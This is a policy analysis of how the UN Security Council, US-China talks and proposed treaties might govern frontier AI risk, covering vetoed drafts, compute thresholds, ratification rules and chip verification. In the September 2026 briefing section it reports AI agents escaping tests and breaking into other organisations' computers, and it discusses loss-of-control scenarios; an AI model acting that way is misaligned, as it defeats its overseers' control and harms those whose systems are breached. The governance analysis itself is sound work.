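| September 2025 | AI in general; a South Korean initiative | No agreed text, but four members issued their own statement in December |
| 2 September 2026 | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts; an informal dialogue | No agreed text |
| 23 September 2026 | Risks of frontier AI; a French initiative | No agreed text |
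| 24 November 2026 | Conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change | Requests from the Secretary-General for common safety baselines and testing methods |

At the first meeting, Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that a system that helps people understand biology could also help them build biological weapons, according to a United Nations press summary. Reuters' *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'* reports that China's ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate work on guiding principles. Russia's deputy ambassador doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all and preferred expert talks elsewhere, which he thought could take several years.

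The American position has changed most. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that nine months later, under a new president, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that his government would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide.

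The December 2025 statement shows how far the Council was from a common view. Slovenia wrote it in the last days of its term, and only France, Denmark and Greece backed it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. A statement from four of the fifteen members is not an act of the Council.

In the November 2026 debate, Secretary-General Guterres spoke mainly about AI in warfare, AI-driven falsehoods and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. According to Xinhua, he said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. The Council had met on the safety of AI models two months earlier, but by November it had largely returned to its usual subject of armed conflict.

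### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI. In the months before it, AI agents had several times escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers.

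France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people the expertise to carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). This argument ties frontier AI to threats the Council already deals with, but it gives the Council little reason to act on loss of control over AI. Liberia's ambassador claimed more broadly that any technology affecting war, sovereignty or geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". By that test the Council could also take up microchips or satellites, so some governments would resist it.

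The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and from three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked for the most, including a collective agreement that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and later that it was safe to deploy. They would need a licence and liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation or nuclear energy. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He said companies could slow down, rejecting their claim that competition leaves them no choice.

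Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted quick, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another about new weaknesses. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe.

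Amodei proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and to verify that others were keeping their promises. Finally, he asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter for global security.

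Verification is the hard part of this plan. A state could use a model to design a pathogen on a few computers in a closed laboratory, and inspectors would have little to look for from outside. A ban on helping terrorists is easier because each government can enforce it against people on its own territory.

Delangue thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He suggested that companies be required to share full records of what their agents do, and he wanted more open-source AI. His call for more open-source AI conflicts with Bengio's request, because requiring a licence to deploy a model has little effect once anyone can download it.

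Bengio did not ask the Council for a Chapter VII resolution, and most of what the executives wanted could begin without one.

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about losing control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). He offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits and warned that international dialogue, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

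China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", as quoted in English in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He asked states to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to act firmly against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He said humans must keep the final decision in military uses of AI. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese adds that he wanted a global framework with broad consensus soon and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides.

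### What each permanent member wants

American officials present their position as a defence of innovation. President Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). He told the General Assembly the day before the briefing that he would reject efforts to control the technology. A global duty to test frontier models would fall mainly on American companies and give rival governments some say in how those companies work.

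But the administration has shown interest in controlling biological weapons. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. An earlier Republican administration drafted Resolution 1540 with Britain. American diplomats could therefore support a short text on terrorists and AI as a weapons-control measure, provided that it created no new body and set no testing rules for American companies.

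Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. Fu repeated this in November. He also opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). This is evidently a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips. China would probably accept a duty to keep AI from terrorists, but it would scrutinize any list of controlled models or equipment, because the United States could cite the list to justify its export policy.

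China also has an alternative to the Council. It promoted the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which it describes as the first intergovernmental body for AI. It can seek support from developing countries there and in the General Assembly without American consent.

Russia wants each state to set its own AI controls. Its deputy ambassador told the September briefing that human control over AI comes first and that any international dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, Xinhua's 谭 reports. A consensus rule would let Russia block a text in any forum, as it did in the talks on autonomous weapons. Keeping the dialogue intergovernmental would reduce the role of companies and campaigners.

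Russia has no company close to the AI frontier, so mandatory tests would affect it little. It has more to lose from rules on military AI, which it is using in Ukraine. A text on biological weapons might also revive the dispute over Russia's allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Russia asked the Council to investigate them in November 2022, and only China voted with it. Russian diplomats could ask for a similar inquiry in return for their support.

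France and Britain are the most likely sponsors. Barrot wants states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for AI. France has also signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call. The French developer Mistral would face fewer barriers abroad if countries used the same tests.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. He plans to seek a single set of global safety standards at the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. The G20 includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, so it would be a good place to find out what they could accept, though it can't bind anyone. Britain also runs a large government institute for testing AI, whose methods would gain influence if they became part of a global standard. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989.

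### The American-Chinese incident channel

American officials were rejecting global governance at the UN while negotiating with China about AI incidents. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the two sides kept chip export controls out of these talks.

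The presidents agreed to an AI safety channel during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that both governments announced it on 26 September and agreed to work faster on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

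On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries planned to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight.

The one-page Chinese announcement gave few details. Officials would have to settle what counts as an incident, how quickly to give a warning, and whether to tell other countries. For example, if an American agent broke into a hospital network in Brazil, neither government would necessarily think the channel covered it.

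A useful comparison is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both already had a hotline, and both could recognise such an accident. Experience between the United States and China has been less encouraging. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and a channel is of little use if one side stays silent to show displeasure.

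The arrangement matters to the Council because it shows which kind of cooperation the American government accepts, a direct warning between two governments with no UN body involved. If officials agree on a definition of a serious incident, France or Britain could use it in a resolution. The two powers might also decide that their own channel makes a resolution unnecessary.

### Two vetoed drafts

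In recent years the Council has voted on two drafts that are useful comparisons for an AI resolution. One proposed adding a new kind of threat to the Council's work, and the other restated a duty that states had accepted decades earlier.

On 13 December 2021, Ireland and Niger put forward a draft resolution on climate change and security. It would have asked the Secretary-General to take climate risks into account in the UN's conflict prevention work and to report within two years. It did not require anyone to cut emissions. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia and India voted against it and China abstained.

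Russia's ambassador said the text would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India, an elected member without a veto, argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate convention, where every state takes part. It also accused rich countries of failing to provide the money they had promised. China shared many of these doubts.

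Governments could raise all of these arguments again in a debate on AI. They could object that the Global Dialogue is the proper place for the subject, that developing countries need capacity more than restrictions, and that the resolution would give the Council a pretext for interfering in national policy.

Germany prepared a similar climate draft in 2020 but did not put it to a vote, partly because the Trump administration opposed it. The Biden administration supported the 2021 draft, but it still failed. A coalition that waits for a different American president in January 2029 could therefore still be blocked by another permanent member.

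The vote on weapons in space took place on 24 April 2024. The United States and Japan had drafted a text affirming that states must not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, as the Outer Space Treaty has required since 1967. It also urged states not to develop weapons for that purpose. American officials had said that Russia was working on a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. Thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained.

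Russia's ambassador dismissed the vote as a show. He objected that the draft dealt only with weapons of mass destruction and left states free to put other weapons in space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment against all weapons in space, but it got seven of the nine votes it needed. A separate Russian draft the next month also got seven votes.

So a sponsor can't assume that a text is safe from a veto because it repeats existing law. The first two paragraphs of the model resolution on AI and biological weapons do little more than spell out Resolution 1540, but a permanent member could still veto them if it thought the sponsors were trying to embarrass it. They have one advantage over the space draft, which is that a ban on helping terrorists with AI doesn't imply wrongdoing by any permanent member. The space draft concerned a weapon that one of the five was suspected of building.

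Any permanent member can veto the resolution, so the chance of avoiding a veto is the product of each member's chance of not using one. The figures below are guesses, meant only to illustrate the calculation. They assume that France and Britain are in favour and that China, Russia and the United States decide independently.

| Text | Chance of no US veto | Chance of no Russian veto | Chance of no Chinese veto | Chance of no veto at all |
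|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test frontier models | 10% | 50% | 70% | 4% |
| Ban on helping terrorists with AI | 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| The same ban, after the US and China have agreed on it | 95% | 60% | 95% | 54% |

Agreement between the United States and China would help a great deal but would not guarantee adoption. In both vetoed cases, China abstained and Russia was the only permanent member to vote no. An AI resolution would therefore need the kind of advance agreement among all five permanent members that Resolution 1540 had.

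### Adapting what the Council already has

*Aware but Unwired*, the report that New York University's Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the French briefing, argues that the permanent members are too divided to create a committee on AI or even a separate agenda item. According to the report, the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct others can trace, while AI involves private companies and systems whose workings are hard to observe.

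The report finds five gaps, one of which is that it is unclear how Article 39 applies to AI. Another is that the Council has no regular access to technical experts. Its presidency rotates every month, so scientists get a hearing when the country holding it is interested in the subject. The UN's scientific panel has no regular slot on the Council's schedule.

The report also finds that the Council does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. For example, a briefing on a civil war might include the number of people killed by drones but not whether software selected them as targets. The Council's existing mechanisms also struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved. If a militia uses a modified commercial model in an attack, investigators may have to find out what the militia, the person who modified the model and the original developer each did.

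The last gap is that the Council lags behind other parts of the UN in using AI for tasks such as early warning, mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The centre recommends that the Council adapt existing tools by holding regular briefings on AI, including AI in its analysis of each conflict, having its expert groups look for violations that involve the technology, and clarifying when AI might contribute to a threat to the peace. The September briefing gives this advice some support, since France got AI discussed at a high level but the meeting produced no new body.

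The advice is much less useful for extreme risks, though, because the Council's country files cover places such as Libya and South Sudan but not the United States or China, where companies build most frontier models. Analysts could follow the files and never examine a dangerous training run. Regular briefings by the scientific panel and work on Article 39 would help more, because they would prepare members to recognise a serious AI incident quickly.

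A veto can also end an existing expert group. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Again, 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. Eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, then set up their own monitoring team. It can publish its findings, but it has no UN mandate, and other states have no duty to cooperate with it.

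### Ways around a veto

A coalition that can't get a binding resolution has four main alternatives, and each gives up some legal force.

| Route | Who can stop it | What it loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding Council resolution | Any permanent member, or seven members who withhold their votes | The duty to comply under Article 25 and priority over other treaties under Article 103 | A formal Council position, and tasks for UN officials |
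| Presidential statement | Any of the 15 members | The same, and also the weight of a recorded vote | A position that all 15 members accept |
| Guidance from an existing committee | Usually any of its 15 members | The guidance itself creates no duty | The binding duties that it explains |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority, or more than a third of those voting on security questions | Any duty for states, and the power to impose sanctions | Broad political support, and new UN bodies if the Assembly wants them |

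Only the General Assembly avoids the veto entirely. A non-binding Council resolution is still a substantive decision, so a permanent member can block it, as the climate draft shows. But members have less reason to object to a non-binding resolution. It could ask the scientific panel to brief the Council twice a year, or recognise that terrorists' use of AI might threaten peace, without ordering any government to change its laws.

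A presidential statement is a text the Council's president reads out on behalf of all members. It needs every member's agreement, so Pakistan, for example, could block one while it sits on the Council, even though it has no veto. The Swiss statement of October 2024 shows that all fifteen members can agree on general language about science. Agreeing on a sentence about loss of control would be harder, given what Kratsios told the Council.

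Committee guidance could be the most useful route for biological risks. In October 2022, the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted a declaration in India on terrorists' use of new technologies, and in December 2023 it followed with non-binding principles on drones. The 1540 committee could similarly explain that a state's existing duty to prevent terrorists from developing biological weapons also applies when they get help from an AI model. This would create no new obligation, but governments could no longer plausibly claim that they hadn't been told how the existing one applied.

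The United States and Russia would both have to agree to the guidance, which would be difficult because they already disagree about how much freedom the committee's experts should have. The guidance also could not create a new duty to test models, because a state could reasonably reply that the Council had never decided to impose one.

The General Assembly could say much more. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, it can meet within 24 hours when a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. Any nine Council members can call the session through a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Eleven members did so over Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including sanctions, but each state decides whether to follow them.

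Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of any veto. In May 2024 Russia had to explain there why it vetoed the space draft. These debates add a little political pressure against using the veto, though they can't overturn one. A government may find it uncomfortable to explain why it blocked a text against bioterrorism.

That December the Assembly adopted, by a large majority, a resolution of its own against weapons of mass destruction in space. It created no new duty and could not make Russia reveal what it was building. An earlier Assembly resolution had better results. In October 1963 the Assembly called on states to keep such weapons out of orbit, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty made this duty binding. The 1963 call worked largely because the United States and the Soviet Union had already said they would comply.

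## How would the framework become a treaty?

A General Assembly resolution can prepare the way for a treaty, as the 1963 resolution on space weapons did, but governments still have to agree to negotiate one. By early December 2026 they had not done so for extreme AI risks, and no UN body had a mandate to draft a treaty. President Erdoğan of Türkiye, who in September called a convention long overdue, also asked governments to speed up its preparation, according to Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026).

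The best-known campaign for a treaty is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups, CeSIA and The Future Society, launched in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and that deadline is about to pass. Its examples include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, and developing systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down. More than 300 prominent people have signed it.

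The campaign wants the agreement to be in operation by that date, with strong enforcement. Its list of next steps is more modest. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from willing states would start treaty talks themselves. With less than four weeks left, neither seems to have happened. The organisers report that the same six dangers, including loss of control, offensive hacking and autonomous weapons, came up independently in every workshop they held. That is encouraging, but agreeing on topics is much easier than agreeing on wording. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, for example, since 2014.

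### Who calls the talks, and how they vote

Supporters could hold a separate conference or ask the General Assembly for a mandate, which would open the talks to every UN member. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados gave the main argument for this route in September, when she asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

However, opponents can bargain over the mandate before the talks begin, and they might exclude military AI, as they did with the UN's scientific panel. At a separate conference, the host decides whom to invite and can ask governments to accept the aim before they join, as the landmine coalition did. But the host also has to find money and staff, and the states that matter most can decline to attend.

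The voting rule involves a similar choice. Consensus would let any state block the text, while a majority could adopt a treaty without the states whose participation matters most. The 117 states that approved the UN's AI panel over American opposition could easily adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote if they voted the same way. Yet the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, according to The Next Web (2026), citing the panel's July report.

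Negotiators can also seek consensus first and vote only if they can't reach it. The talks on the cybercrime convention and the High Seas Treaty both had this rule, and both texts passed without a final vote. In the cybercrime talks, Iran forced votes on several human-rights clauses and lost, and the committee then adopted the whole text by consensus. This rule seems best for AI, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

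### One full text or a framework convention

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, prefer to begin with a convention that states general aims and add protocols later, rather than put all the duties in a single treaty from the start. Their paper, for the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making decisions about it legitimately. They list nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and would negotiate the one on public safety first. They would leave most new institutions to the protocols so that governments could agree on the convention quickly.

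This design might attract poorer countries that care more about access than about loss of control, since the convention would promise to deal with their concerns too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments should commit to sharing the gains from AI before anyone has made them, because they are more likely to accept and honour such a commitment if they make it early.

Governments might ratify the general convention and never finish the protocol that contains the real duties. They could reduce this risk by adopting both on the same day. The General Assembly did this in 2000 with its convention on organised crime and two protocols, on human trafficking and migrant smuggling.

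A framework convention on AI already exists, but it was designed to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than to prevent extreme risks. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI, and states outside Europe can join. It excludes national defence, does not oblige members to apply it to national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. Each member can decide how to apply it to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. It sets no limits on dangerous capabilities, so a state could comply fully while a company there trained a model that nobody could control.

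Whatever form the treaty takes, members need a way to change technical limits without ratifying the treaty again. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten controls on chemicals it already covers if two-thirds vote in favour, including majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it. An AI treaty could use this method for its thresholds, though some governments would hesitate to let a conference of members restrict their most valuable companies.

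### Four drafts compared

Besides the CIGI proposal, three drafts show how far a treaty might go. The earliest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a short text that would limit the number of computing operations anyone may use to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed such proposals and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require developers of large models to pass audits and might require them to pause.

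The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

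| Draft | Main duties | Threshold | Members | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI framework convention | Licences for risky systems, a joint international laboratory for riskier ones, a ban on the worst | Four levels of risk, with no fixed number of operations | A core group first, eventually every state | An agency monitors compliance; a political council can impose sanctions |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits of models, information security and company governance | A level of training computation | States whose AI safety institutes work as a network | The institutes can pause development |
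| MIRI agreement | A ban on large training runs and some research; monitoring of AI chips | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Compute-cap treaty | A ban on developing, possessing or using large systems; regulation of smaller ones | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; regulation above 10²¹ | Any state | National authorities at first, then a new agency |

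The fixed thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Two of the drafts would therefore forbid training another model like it. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models, but Miotti's text also bans possession and use, so a university with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would have to delete it. A single advanced chip could reach the lower threshold in Miotti's text within weeks. By comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations.

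The drafts differ most over what to do when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues note that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous biology is probably harmless, but one that does well may still not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests randomised trials of whether a model helps non-experts. If a treaty allowed a pause only after a trial had shown that a model was dangerous, officials could spend months running the trial while developers trained the next model.

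Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. They cite nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If an AI treaty used that figure, and scientists' estimates for a new model ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the model would fail. The developer would have a good reason to pay for better research. Scher and colleagues go further. They would ban large training runs rather than test each model, because they think developers could pass the point of no return without noticing. Such a rule is easier to apply, but it would also stop many harmless models.

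The MIRI agreement would give the United States and China unusual power. They would form its executive council, which other states might later join. Either could veto a decision of the technical body, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. A country such as India could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable all its larger groups of AI chips. The small council is meant to make decisions quickly, but it would surely add to many governments' existing fear of gatekeeping.

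Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their agreement yet, so they sketch a gradual path to it. The United States and China would start by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information, then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow. The incident channel that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in September could be an early step.

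### When would the treaty take effect?

Negotiators must also decide which states have to ratify the treaty before it enters into force. If they name essential states, any one of those states can block it. The nuclear test ban treaty named 44 and still lacks ratification from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each of 44 governments independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 41%.

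A treaty that took effect once any 60 states ratified it could leave out every major developer. The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. No country produced much more than a fifth of emissions, so none could block the agreement alone.

AI computing power is far more concentrated. The Next Web puts China's share at roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The table shows what would happen if negotiators required a minimum share of computing power as well as a minimum number of ratifications.

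| Share required | Could it start without the United States? | Could it start without China? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | Yes, if China joins with countries that hold half of the rest | Yes |
| 55% | No | Yes |
| 80% | No | Yes, if countries that hold half of the rest join the United States |
| 90% | No | No |

Any requirement above 25% gives the United States a veto, and any requirement above 85% gives China one too. The 55% rule from the Paris Agreement would let the treaty bind American companies while China stayed outside, which American senators would be unlikely to accept. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Norway counts as American or Norwegian.

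A treaty that needs few ratifications to take effect can still put pressure on large states to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th, which came in October 1996. If the United States had stayed out, its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions, and it would have missed the first elections to the convention's executive council. The United States and China both ratified four days before the convention took effect. This pressure would be weaker for AI, because other countries depend on American chips and models more than American companies depend on theirs.

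A better solution may be to start different duties at different times. For example, the treaty could enter into force after 40 ratifications, and its members could then set up a secretariat, report incidents and train inspectors. The limits on AI training would begin only when both the United States and China had joined, so neither would have to accept them before the other. The other members could prepare without waiting for either country, but the limits might never begin.

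### What inspectors would have to check

The United States and China are unlikely to accept limits unless each can check that the other complies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) found that scientists cannot yet read the inner workings of a model well enough to prove much about it to another party. The paper considers computing hardware one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI needs a lot of it and large data centres are hard to hide. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

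In the simplest method, developers notify an authority before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power check for this notice before giving developers access. The board thinks this is technically feasible. The method would work less well against a government that trains models in its own data centres, so a treaty between rivals would need stronger checks.

| What a state claims | How others could check | What remains unproven |
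|---|---|---|
| It has declared all its large groups of AI chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use, visits and whistleblowers | Whether they would find small sites and smuggled chips |
| The chips are running existing models, not training new ones | Meters for power use and for data traffic between chips | Whether a state could disguise training as ordinary use |
| Training stayed within the limits | Logs, with a sample of the work run again on trusted machines | Whether this can protect commercial and military secrets |
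| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Secure hardware that confirms which model is running | Whether the hardware can withstand a state's engineers |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends logging what chips do and rerunning some of the work. Suppose a forbidden training run appears in the logs as 300 separate jobs, and inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs. If rerunning any one of the 300 would expose the violation, the chance of missing them all is about 5%. The method works only for chips that inspectors know about.

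Hidden chips are a serious problem because a forbidden run would need fairly few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days, and 16 in two years, so their agreement would monitor any group of more than 16. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If there were 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 could still complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks.

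Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep in touch with. Even so, a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a data centre.

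The MIRI draft also relied on existing models being of little help in advancing AI research, which was plausible in August 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so inspectors would also have to check how people are using existing models. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new one.

Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build hardware that could prove what a chip is doing without revealing secrets. In the Scientific Advisory Board's survey of opinion, the most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic was that such hardware is impossible. Newer proposals try to avoid the wait for new chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could add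 to existing machines, using parts already on sale, while confidential data stays inside the building. The equipment is still only a design, published with an invitation for readers to look for flaws before anyone builds it for laboratory tests.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo reports that others are working on pilot systems, and asks companies and governments which claims they most need to prove. A coalition could answer that question and pay for the tests now. Otherwise, the work would start only after the treaty talks and take two years even on an optimistic schedule.

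Inspectors also need a right of entry. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would both have to approve any surprise inspection, so each could refuse one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member has ever requested one, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. An AI treaty would do better to make visits routine, so that no country has to accuse another first.

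### Sending a violation to the Security Council

If inspectors find a violation, the treaty can provide for referring it to the Security Council. Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Russia used in 2022, members can complain to the Council, and all members must cooperate with any investigation it starts. But without inspectors, the accuser has to supply the evidence, and other governments have to decide whether to trust it.

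Nuclear inspections offer a better model. When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, its board reports the state to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and by the end of the year the Council had ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and imposed sanctions. The agency's findings did not settle the political argument, but they gave the Council more reliable evidence than an accusation from a rival state.

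Two of the AI drafts include a similar link. Miotti would require governments to tell the Council about anyone they suspected of developing a highly dangerous system. In the MIRI draft, the executive council could take serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as its counterpart in the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

Referral to the Security Council has an obvious weakness because the United States and China, which control about 90% of the computing power, can both veto its decisions. Referral would therefore work mainly against countries that share the remaining 10%. To affect the United States or China, the treaty would need penalties that do not depend on the Council, such as an automatic halt to trade in chips and chipmaking equipment.

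Scher and colleagues would also allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres where someone was trying to build superintelligence. They invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers already disagree about whether a state may strike before one begins. An attack on a training run would be harder still to justify. A treaty could not remove this problem, because the Charter's ban on the use of force prevails over it and protects states outside the treaty.

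### Ratification at home

In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties, and it is unlikely to reject one that the leadership has signed. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify one, which means 67 if all 100 vote. No party has held that many seats since 1967, so a treaty needs support from both parties.

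The president first sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and can propose conditions. The full Senate then votes. It approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010 but rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, when only 48 senators supported it. A convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled partly on American law, failed in 2012 with 61 votes in favour and 38 against. An AI treaty would face opposition from senators who want to stay ahead of China, and presumably from some of the companies it would restrict.

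Congress would also have to pass laws to carry out the treaty. The law for the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for search warrants when a company turns inspectors away, but it also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress added the same exception to an AI law, China would probably demand one too, and the most sensitive data centres would then be closed to inspectors.

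A ban on research could also conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so it remains unclear how far the government can restrict dangerous ideas.

A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missiles this way in 1972. In today's Senate this would usually take 60 votes to end debate, seven fewer than a treaty needs. A president can also join some agreements alone if existing law covers the duties. That might be enough for an incident hotline, but existing American law gives no clear power to ban large training runs or to let foreign inspectors into private data centres.

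Agreements that a president joins alone are also easy to leave. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate approval adds only a little security, since President George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty on missile defences in 2002 without asking the Senate. Scher and colleagues mention a physical safeguard, a switch that would let each power permanently disable the other's large groups of AI chips. The threat of losing those chips would strongly discourage leaving the treaty, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.
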